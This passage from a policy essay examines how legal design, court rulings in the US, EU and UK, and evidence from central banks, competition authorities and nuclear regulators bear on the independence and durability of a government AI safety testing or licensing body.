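Now suppose that criminals are attacking hospitals, and a new model could help defend them. Its benefit is 200 and its unavoidable harm is 120. The delegate counts harm double, so it values a full release at 200 − 240 = −40 and would like to block it. But the government would override the block, because it would gain 80 from the release and lose only 30 by overriding. The delegate can instead offer to release the model only to hospital security teams, with a benefit of 120 and a harm of 65. The delegate values this at −10, so it still dislikes it but prefers it to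 a full release. The government gets 55 from the restricted release. Overriding would gain it only 25 more, which is less than the 30 it would lose, so it accepts the offer.

If the government could get its way by a private telephone call, at a cost of only 2, it would call in both cases.

| Arrangement | Ordinary model | Emergency model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pressure | Developer skips safety work; society gets 20 | Full release; society gets 80 |
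| Open override | Developer does the work; society gets 40 | Restricted release; society gets 55 |
| No override | Developer does the work; society gets 40 | Delegate blocks the model; society gets 0 |

With these numbers, secret pressure is better than open override only if emergencies make up more than 44 percent of cases. Having no override is never better than having an open one, but this result rests on the generous assumption that the government overrides only when society gains.

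In 1967, after the Coyne affair, Canada gave its finance minister the power to issue the Bank of Canada a written directive on monetary policy. The directive must be specific and cover a stated period, and the minister must first consult the governor and obtain cabinet approval. The government must publish the directive with its reasons and lay it before parliament within about 15 sitting days. People generally expect that a governor who received one would resign. No government has ever issued one, according to the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*, which lists similar powers in Australia, England, India and New Zealand. The publicity and the likely resignation may deter ministers, or governors may give way in private.

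Mihov and Sibert doubt that Lohmann's scheme would work as well in practice. A government would have to choose a banker with exactly the right preferences and set exactly the right penalty for an override. Britain's version allows overrides in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government can describe almost any circumstances that way. An AI law that allowed overrides in a "national emergency" would have the same weakness, particularly if ministers described competition with foreign developers as an emergency.

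Kronick and colleagues compare four ways to handle the Canadian power. Parliament could leave it alone, or remove it and rely on dismissing a governor who misbehaves, which might take a long court fight. It could allow a directive only after the bank has missed its inflation target for some time and explained why. Or it could require the minister to bring a motion before the House of Commons first, which they prefer. An AI body has no inflation target to miss, so the third option would be hard to copy. A debate before the override would suit a decision on licensing, but a vote could take too long in an emergency, and members could not openly discuss a weakness that attackers might use. For urgent cases, the law could let the minister act at once, but end the override after, say, ten days unless parliament approves it.

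An open override does not end secret pressure by itself, because a private call is still easier than using the override. The law would also have to void every other instruction and require the body to record and publish any attempt to give one.

### Three attacks on one body

The invented testing unit described earlier found, before an election, that a new model could guide an attack on a hospital network. If the unit had the strong statute from the table, a duty to publish within 30 days and a legal right to test models before release, a minister who wanted to suppress the finding would have three obvious options.

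The minister's most dramatic option is to dismiss the head. The minister would have to give a reason unrelated to policy, and the head could challenge it in court, but a court might take a year and the election is five weeks away. The succession rule protects the report in the meantime. If the board's chosen deputy takes over and faces the same publication deadline, the dismissal causes a scandal without stopping publication. Under the weak statute, the minister could replace the head the same afternoon with someone who would withdraw the report.

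A budget cut works more slowly than a dismissal, and protection against removal does not prevent it. Suppose the unit spends $60 million a year, of which $40 million comes from fees fixed by law and $20 million from a five-year grant. The minister can threaten only the grant, and only when it comes up for renewal. Under the weak statute, the whole $60 million would be at risk every year. Even the stronger arrangement can leave the unit underfunded without an obvious cut, because if the number of models to test doubles while the budget stays the same, the unit has half as much money for each. Fees that rise with the number of models tested would help.

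Blocking a report is the easiest way for a minister to interfere, and secure jobs and funding do not directly prevent it. A duty to publish does, provided that the minister cannot decide what counts as secret. If ministers may override that duty, they should have to sign an order acknowledging that they are withholding a safety finding.

| Attack | Devices that answer it | Route still open |
|---|---|---|
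| Dismissing the head | Removal protection, shared appointment, an automatic successor | Pressing the head to resign |
| Cutting the budget | Fees fixed by law, a multi-year grant | Freezing the budget as work grows |
| Blocking the report | Publication deadline, final decisions, open override | Claims of secrecy |

A founding statute supports all of these devices. Access to models matters mostly for the next report. If access is voluntary, a developer angered by this report could withhold its next model from the testers, and the minister would not need to block anything.

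### Rules that age

Devices that make a body hard to weaken can also make its rules hard to update. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. If that rate continued, the length would double about 13 times over a four-year term, a roughly ten-thousandfold increase.

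METR's trend may not continue, and software tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the reported pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress. Even if each doubling took twice as long, task lengths would grow a hundredfold in four years. A legislature therefore does not have to settle the dispute to see that a number written into law will soon be out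 of date.

Suppose a law required testing for any model that could complete tasks four times as long as the best model could when the law passed. At the reported pace, the leading model would reach that threshold in about seven months. A year later, the leading models would be ten times past it, and many cheap models would probably have crossed it too. The body would then have to test models that no longer stood out, with no legal way to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. The test itself may also stop being useful. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. One advantage of a fixed threshold is that ministers cannot lower the standard without a public vote.

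If the body can update the threshold, it can respond within weeks. But if a government gets a compliant director appointed, that director could weaken the rules just as quickly. A partial solution is to let the body change the tests and thresholds but not the level of acceptable risk. The body would publish its reasons for each change, and any change that exempted more models could take effect after a delay long enough for parliament to object.

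Scheduled review gives elected politicians a regular say without letting them intervene in single cases. Canada's government and central bank have renewed their inflation-target agreement every five years since 1995, and the target has stayed at 2 percent. The 2021 renewal added passages about other aims, including maximum employment, which Kronick and colleagues regard as the start of mission creep. Five years between reviews would be much too long for AI tests, since it would cover nearly 17 doublings at METR's pace. That interval might be reasonable for the body's mandate and funding, with its tests reviewed every year.

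The law must also say what happens if the legislature misses a review. The safer default is for the body's powers to continue, although an outdated mandate may then survive for years. If the powers expired instead, opponents could abolish the body by doing nothing, and a developer facing a halt would have a strong reason to lobby for delay. Letting a particular threshold expire could do less damage, provided that the body can replace it before it lapses.

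## How far does the law allow a government body to be independent?

A legislature can write protection from dismissal, long terms and guaranteed funding into a statute, but the courts may not enforce all of these provisions. Since June 2026, the US Congress has been largely unable to stop the president from dismissing officials who have power over private companies. EU law limits how much an agency may decide. The British Parliament can grant a body as much power and protection as it likes, but it cannot stop a later Parliament from taking them away.

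### The American rule from 1935 to 2026

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, but impeachment is its only provision for removing officials. In 1926 the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it limited that power. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

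The Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the commission helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by advising on remedies. It called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that the commissioners exercised no part of the president's executive power. Congress later used the same structure for dozens of agencies, including those that oversee nuclear power and dangerous consumer products.

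In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. He held that the FTC does this when it writes binding rules, judges cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. On his reading, the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the commissioners are using the president's authority. The president must therefore be able to dismiss them for any reason, and Congress cannot make them independent.

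Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame. If a protected commission refused to license an AI model that hospitals needed, voters could not punish the commissioners, and the president could truthfully say that the White House had no control over the decision. He added that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more dependent on Congress. To support this, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent.

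Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution's values include stability and impartial administration as well as accountability to the president, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them when they make a law. She also argued that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they chose its chair, could use the budget process to press for their policies and could dismiss a commissioner for real misconduct. The commission's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

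Sotomayor's best evidence was what had happened to the FTC. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners can come from one party, and all serve staggered seven-year terms. These rules had little effect once the president could dismiss commissioners at will, and only two were left by the time of the ruling.

Roberts's argument about blame is strongest when the public can see what the president has done and why. A president who dismisses an AI official for refusing to approve a model need only cite the administration's priorities, and voters may never learn which decision was at stake. But under the dissent's approach, voters who dislike a protected commission's decisions may have to wait years for its membership to change.

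Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control those agencies and can veto any law that would take the powers back. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, although it granted the powers by a simple majority. A Congress that creates an AI regulator today should therefore assume that future presidents will control every power it grants.

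### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook could stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve while she challenged her dismissal. The president had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that, before joining the central bank, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. The law allows the president to dismiss a governor only "for cause". The Court held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It did not decide whether the allegation was true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

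The government thought "cause" covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook thought it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts, again writing for the majority, chose a "substantial threshold" between the two, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the stated reason shows that the governor is unfit or is a pretext for appointing someone more agreeable. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish legal cause more carefully than Trump did.

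The majority also held, based on history, that the Constitution allows this protection. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, so it gave the power to create money to a bank run by directors who answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second Bank (1816) had similar freedom. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from political interference.

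This story closely resembles the theory of time inconsistency, since Congress limited its own power to make a promise believable. The same reasoning could support an independent AI regulator, and Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. But the majority did not create an exception for every field in which politicians struggle to keep promises. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents before allowing another.

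The Federal Reserve exception is a poor foundation for a new kind of agency because its historical and legal basis is disputed. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that the Federal Reserve's structure came more from political compromises needed to pass the law than from a deliberate choice to follow the early banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in the FTC case but dissented in the Federal Reserve case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

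### Which American designs remain

The table shows what the two rulings probably mean for different kinds of AI body. "Closed" means Congress can no longer protect the body's leaders from dismissal by the president, though it can still create the body.

| Design | Protection from the president | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission that licenses or halts models | Closed | It would exercise executive power |
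| Advisory body that tests models by agreement and reports | Probably open | A power to demand models could change the answer |
| Office within Congress | Open for testing and reporting, closed for enforcement | It would depend on Congress |
| State agency | Open, subject to state law | Congress can override state law |
| New body modeled on the Federal Reserve | Probably closed | It would have no founding-era ancestor |
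| Testing unit inside a department | Uncertain | The Court has not said whether lower-ranking officials can keep protection |

Congress can still limit what a licensing commission does, even though the president can dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as requiring a quorum, requiring a supermajority for decisions, and setting procedures the agency must follow.

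The effect of such rules depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needs four votes for any decision. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the other three cannot decide anything. Under a law that forbids release without a license, no new model can be released, so the president has a reason to fill the seats. But if the law allows release unless the commission objects, the commission can no longer block any model.

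A duty to publish test results would survive a director's dismissal better than a fixed term would. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court observed that without removal protection, a term sets only the maximum time an official can serve, because the official may have to leave at any time. A publication deadline would still bind the next director, but if a politically compliant successor missed it, someone would have to persuade a court or Congress to enforce the law.

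An advisory body has a better chance of keeping its removal protection. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cited an earlier case that placed investigating and informing in this category. But elsewhere in the opinion he described investigative powers as typically executive. Sotomayor thought the ruling could apply even to the Chemical Safety Board, whose task is to investigate chemical disasters. A body that tested models by agreement with developers and reported to Congress would probably keep its protection. If it could order a developer to hand over a model, it would look much more like an agency enforcing a law against a private company. An American body with guaranteed access to models, which existing AI bodies most need, might therefore lose its protection from removal by the president.

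Placing the testers in an office within Congress could partly solve this problem, because congressional committees can themselves demand information to help them make laws, and the office could examine what they obtained. It could not fine developers or halt models, since the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. The office would also depend on legislators instead of the president, and they could cut its budget after an unwelcome report.

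A state can give an agency more independence, because these rulings interpret the federal president's powers and do not apply to governors. A state constitution might allow a licensing commission whose members the governor cannot dismiss at will. States already investigate AI companies, and *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported one such investigation in June 2026. But Congress can override state law, and a state agency would probably have less access to secret intelligence about cyberattacks or weapons than a federal one.

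Copying the Federal Reserve's structure would probably not work. Congress could give an AI body seven governors and 14-year terms, but the body would still lack the Fed's historical precedent, which dates to 1791. The closest early example might be the Mint Board, which checked the quality of new coins and included the chief justice. Justice Sotomayor cited it as a partly independent agency, but the majority thought the president could have removed even the chief justice from that work. Giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve itself is no safer. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed additional regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

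After the rulings, the law is least clear on testing units inside departments, such as CAISSI. Older cases let Congress protect from dismissal some "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and the new ruling did not overturn those cases. But its language is broad, and Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling might also give the president more authority to dismiss ordinary federal employees. If the older cases survive, Congress could protect a testing unit's director but not the commerce secretary, who could still reorganize the unit.

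### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The Supreme Court's ruling does not imply that the White House directed this investigation, and a commission with full removal protection might have opened it too.

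In January 2024 the FTC ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies to provide information about their investments and partnerships because it was concerned about competition. By September 2025 it was asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Between the two inquiries, a new president had chosen a new chair, which the old rule also allowed.

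The ruling makes the most difference when commissioners disagree with the president about a particular case. Suppose they conclude that one developer misled its customers about safety and another did not, but the president wants them to drop the case against the first and pursue the second. Under the old rule they could refuse and keep their posts, but now the president can replace them. This power could also be useful, because a president could push a timid commission to take on a powerful company, and voters would know who was responsible.

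Courts limit what the president could achieve this way. The FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas, and a company can challenge a final order in court. This protects a company facing a weak case more than it protects the public when the commission drops a strong one, because judges seldom review a decision not to prosecute. Gorsuch also warned that a business out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation only to face another's.

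Public trust could suffer even if nobody interferes. Since the administration has feuded with Anthropic, some people might see a well-founded finding against the company as punishment, and a decision to clear it as part of a political deal. In the Federal Reserve case, the majority treated the appearance of independence as essential to the institution. Under the new rule, the FTC can show that its evidence is good, but it can't show that its members were free to reach a different conclusion.

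### How much an EU agency may decide

EU law allows an agency's director to have a secure term, but it restricts the agency's discretion. The restriction comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a levy scheme for scrap metal, and an Italian steel company challenged the levy. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to bodies that did not have it under the founding treaty.

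The Court applied this rule more generously in a 2014 case about short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. Britain, then an EU member, objected to a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, ban the practice in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it. The agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had effects across borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It also had to review any ban at least every three months.

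An EU agency for AI could probably suspend a dangerous model under similar conditions, but it could hardly decide how much risk Europeans should accept. Tucker recommends roughly this division between politicians and experts. But AI risk estimates are so uncertain that even a precise legal limit might leave the agency more discretion than judges would allow.

The AI Office avoids this difficulty because it is part of the European Commission, which gets its authority from the treaties. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, so a minister in Paris or Berlin cannot order the office to drop a case. But the commissioners themselves can direct the office, and they may be thinking about trade negotiations or industrial policy when they do. A separate agency could be freer from the commissioners but would have less discretion. Giving a body both wide discretion and full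 separation, as the European Central Bank has, would probably require changing the treaties.

EU law requires national data protection authorities to be much more independent, acting with "complete independence". In 2010 the Court ruled that Germany had violated this requirement by letting state governments supervise some of them. The Court did not require proof of interference, because the mere risk of political influence might lead an authority to adapt its decisions in advance. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it reorganized the office.

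Germany had argued, much as Roberts later did, that democracy requires the government to supervise officials. The European judges replied that a parliament could appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report, while the courts reviewed whether it obeyed the law. They thought this made the authority accountable enough, even if ministers could not intervene.

The AI Act requires national AI authorities to act independently and impartially, but it does not generally require "complete independence". It does require guarantees similar to complete independence for the authorities that oversee high-risk AI in areas such as policing and border control. A government could therefore have less room to influence the authority that checks police software than the one that checks hiring software.

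### What a British Parliament can promise

Britain has no constitutional document that would let a court strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament could therefore create an AI commission with fees fixed by law, a head whom ministers could not dismiss and the power to halt models. It already gives strong protection to the comptroller and auditor general, who audits government spending. The comptroller serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove them only if both houses of Parliament ask.

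The same principle, called parliamentary sovereignty, means that a later Parliament can abolish any such body by an ordinary vote. Parliament can't prevent this by writing a requirement for a larger majority into the law. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 normally required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In 2019, the government failed to win that vote and instead secured an election through a new Act, which needed only a simple majority. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

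To abolish a statutory body, the government would still normally have to introduce a bill, defend it in debate and keep its own members' support. The House of Lords could delay most bills by about a year, which might be long enough to make a hurried attempt to rescue one company's model pointless. The founding law should not let ministers change the body's powers by order, because orders receive much less scrutiny than bills.

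Politics can add protection that the law cannot. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal watchdog. Government bonds fell sharply, and the finance minister lost his job within three weeks. The tax cuts explain much of the reaction, but the lack of a forecast added to investors' doubts. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to make sure the watchdog could assess major tax and spending decisions.

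An AI safety body could not count on such a fast response, because bond markets would not react if a minister suppressed a test report. Its defenders would have to be people who understood the report and could put pressure on the government, such as members of parliamentary committees, hospital leaders or the governing party's own legislators. The body would need their support most just after it had angered a minister, so it would have to win that support beforehand by building a reputation for sound work.

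## Do insulated bodies perform better, and do they last?

An independent body needs a reputation for sound work to survive a fight with a minister, but independence does not guarantee sound work. Most of the evidence on whether independence helps comes from central banks. Many countries have made theirs more independent at different times, and researchers can measure one result, inflation, every month.

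### Inflation under independent central banks

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. From 1955 to 1988, prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by more than 8 percent in Spain, where the central bank had little independence. Political control had little visible effect on growth or unemployment, so countries with independent central banks seemed to keep prices stable without losing growth or jobs.

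Sixteen similar countries make a small sample, and a law may not describe how a central bank works in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. They then used turnover of central bank governors as a rough measure of actual independence, and found that developing countries with frequent turnover had higher inflation. A Bundesbank speech on this research concludes that legal independence lowers inflation only when actual independence backs it up. Similarly, repeated early departures of an AI safety body's directors may be a better indicator of its actual independence than its statute.

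In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies. They found that journals were more likely to print some results than others, so a simple average of published estimates would mislead, but a genuine effect remained after they allowed for this publication bias. In another version of the paper, they reported that the result for OECD countries depended on the index of independence and the period. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015) combined 282 estimates and found that independence was associated with lower inflation both in former communist countries and elsewhere.

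Newer data cover far more countries and years. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli used an index of central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the least to the most independent quarter of the index eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one. This conflicts with the older finding that legal independence had no effect in developing countries. One reason may be that most earlier studies looked for an immediate effect, whereas people need time to decide whether a reform is credible. Romelli (2025) found that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline.

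### Does independence cause low inflation?

Central bank independence and low inflation may both come from a public that wants stable prices. Many German families had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923, and their country might have kept inflation low under any kind of central bank. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that the financial industry, which tends to lose from inflation, presses governments both to keep prices stable and to protect the central bank. When he accounted for this lobby's strength, legal independence explained little about inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that researchers may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one. If so, copying the statute of a country with powerful supporters of AI safety would do little for a country without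 them.

The timing of reforms can also mislead. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* found that governments tend to reform their central banks after high inflation. Suppose inflation in a country is usually 8 percent, rises to 20 percent in one bad year, and falls back to 8 percent after parliament passes a law on independence. Comparing inflation before and after the law would suggest that it cut inflation by 12 points, even if it had no effect. Comparing countries could instead understate the laws' effect, because some of the countries with the worst inflation would have the strongest new laws.

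Athanasopoulos and his colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that makes reform more likely and affects inflation only through reform. Such variables are hard to find, and Rossi, Schomaker and Baumann argued in a 2021 VoxEU column that earlier researchers had not found strong ones. They instead built a causal model of inflation and described the evidence that independence lowers inflation as weak at best.

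A study of 37 advanced economies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found that central banks performed better in countries with better institutions overall, and that independence itself made no significant difference. When inflation surged in 2022, reliance on imports from Russia mattered most. But many rich countries gave their central banks a good deal of independence during the period studied, so independence varied less in this sample than it would in a study of the whole world.

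Together, the studies make some real effect likely, especially in countries whose other institutions are weak, but their estimates of its size differ. An estimate of 3.7 points is too precise for this kind of evidence.

### What happens when a government replaces the governor

A change of central bank governor is easier to study than a general level of independence because it happens on a known date. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They read news coverage to learn why each governor left and why the government chose the successor. They judged 38 percent of the changes to be politically motivated, for example because a president had forced a governor out or appointed an ally. The share was 48 percent in emerging economies and 13 percent in advanced ones.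 Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

Legal independence had almost no relation to how often these political changes happened, which suggests that a government determined to replace a governor can usually do so regardless of the law. The result does not contradict the finding that protective laws lower inflation in the long run, because Bolhuis and colleagues studied fewer countries over a shorter period.

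After a government announced a politically motivated change of central bank governor, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Economic growth also rose for a while, so politicians had something to gain from interfering. Professional forecasters also had less confidence that a politically chosen governor would bring inflation back down. When inflation turned out one percentage point higher than forecast, they raised their inflation predictions for the coming year by 0.79 points under politically chosen governors and by 0.36 points under the others.

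This difference came entirely from governors with unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. Under politically chosen governors with conventional views, the figure was 0.45, not significantly different from the figure for routine appointments. Inflation still tended to rise after these appointments, but long-term inflation expectations did not. An AI testing unit might likewise cope fairly well with the unfair dismissal of its director if the successor were a respected tester, but badly if the successor did not believe in testing.

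Bolhuis and colleagues had to judge politicians' motives from newspapers. Governments that interfere with central banks may also have worse economic problems to begin with. The study controlled for earlier trends in inflation, growth and interest rates, but a government may know about trouble that does not yet show in the statistics.

Governments may also interfere more with appointments because they have lost other means of control. SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government makes its central bank more independent by law and then regains influence through political appointments. It also cites Carola Binder's study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10 percent faced political pressure in an average year. At that rate, a governor with a six-year term would have a 47 percent chance of facing pressure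 at some point, but the risk is very uneven. In four of the economies that Bolhuis and colleagues studied, at least three-quarters of the changes of governor were political, while 11 had no political changes.

### Regulators of particular industries

An AI licensing body would have more in common with a telephone or competition regulator than with a central bank, because it would make decisions about named companies. Researchers know less about how well such regulators work than they do about central banks. New telephone companies have to pay the established company to connect calls to its customers, and in 2006 Edwards and Waverman compared these charges across the EU. Charges were higher where the state owned a large part of the established company, which suggested that governments were using the regulator to protect their own investment. State ownership had less effect where the regulator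 was more independent. A government that owns shares in an AI developer, or depends on one for its military systems, could be tempted to use its regulator in the same way.

However, prices depend on much more than the regulator, and many European countries created their regulators at about the same time as they opened the market to competition. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) therefore studied the quality of regulators' work instead. They looked at competition authorities, which investigate cartels and review mergers, in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. They measured formal independence with 18 features of each authority's founding law, most of which came from Gilardi's index. For quality, they used the star ratings that the trade publication *Global Competition Review* gives each authority every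 year. The ratings combine the judgment of the publication's staff with a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

Koop and Hanretty estimated that an authority that was average in every respect had a 20 percent chance of receiving at least four stars out of five. Raising its formal independence to the level of the top fifth, with nothing else changed, increased that chance to just over 40 percent. Adding 100 staff increased it by less, even though that would have more than doubled the authority's staff in half of their observations. Giving an authority more powers, such as the power to impose fines, helped about as much as independence did.

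Duties to report to politicians did not help. Raising these duties to the level of the top fifth reduced the chance of four stars from 20 percent to 11.6 percent, though this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. Most of the duties were routine, such as sending ministers an annual plan and a detailed budget. They take up staff time and may remind officials what politicians want. A duty to publish test results is rather different, because the public sees the results too. Koop and Hanretty also found no benefit from specialization, which Dewatripont and colleagues had expected to strengthen officials' incentives.

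There are large exceptions to the average. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lower scores for formal independence but rose from four stars to five. Mexico's competition commission had the highest score after a reform in 2013 but received three stars. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) conclude in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012) point out in *Shall the law set them free?* that actual independence improves results only if it leads to different decisions and those decisions turn out well.

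The star ratings also have problems. Only about one in seven of the experts invited to take the survey replied. The publication also gives credit for vigorous enforcement, so independent authorities may get more stars because they are bolder, whether or not their decisions are better. *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?* found that the more independent competition authorities in the EU did investigate more cases and issue more decisions. But a high caseload could mean either that an authority is good at catching cartels or that it has failed to deter them.

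The US Federal Trade Commission could provide a better test. It had one of the highest scores for formal independence and ended the period with a five-star rating. The president can now dismiss its members at will. If its rating fell over the next few years while its budget and powers stayed much the same, that would be evidence that protection from dismissal had helped.

### Promoting nuclear power and policing it

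Like AI safety bodies, nuclear regulators try to prevent disasters that rarely happen. The United States and Japan each at first let the same part of government promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, but later separated the two jobs.

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. In the mid-1960s, its experts updated an earlier estimate of how many people a major accident could kill. The new estimate was much higher, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No more than three of the NRC's five members could come from one party, and the law let the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

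Separation did not quickly change how the regulators behaved. The NRC inherited much of its staff from the old commission. In 1979, four years after it opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power had survived inside the NRC. Its members also thought the five commissioners managed the agency badly, and recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chair more power.

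American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The NRC's stricter rules after the accident probably contributed, as did a new industry organization that inspected plants. Owners also wanted to avoid shutdowns because they cost money. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the 1974 decision.

Critics of the NRC think separation made it too cautious, because it got the blame for accidents but no credit for cheap electricity. Utilities cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century. Rising construction costs and weak demand for electricity contributed heavily to this, and orders had started to fall before the NRC opened. But the critics point to a real danger, that a body with only one mission may ignore the harm its refusals cause.

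In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power, but had not made TEPCO prepare for one.

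In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners serve five-year terms and do not answer to the economy ministry. This time the regulators' behaviour changed quickly. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it, its first such refusal. The new structure does not explain all of this change, since the disaster made everybody more cautious and some reactors stayed shut because of court orders or local opposition.

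Japanese politicians have since regained some influence without dismissing anyone. In 2014 the government let a strict seismologist's term on the authority expire and appointed a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. In 2023 parliament moved the rule on how long reactors may operate into a law that the economy ministry administers.

Political pressure on the American regulator has been more direct. In May 2025, as part of a plan to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and reconsider its approach to radiation limits. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without stating any of the causes the law required, a year before the Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind such protections.

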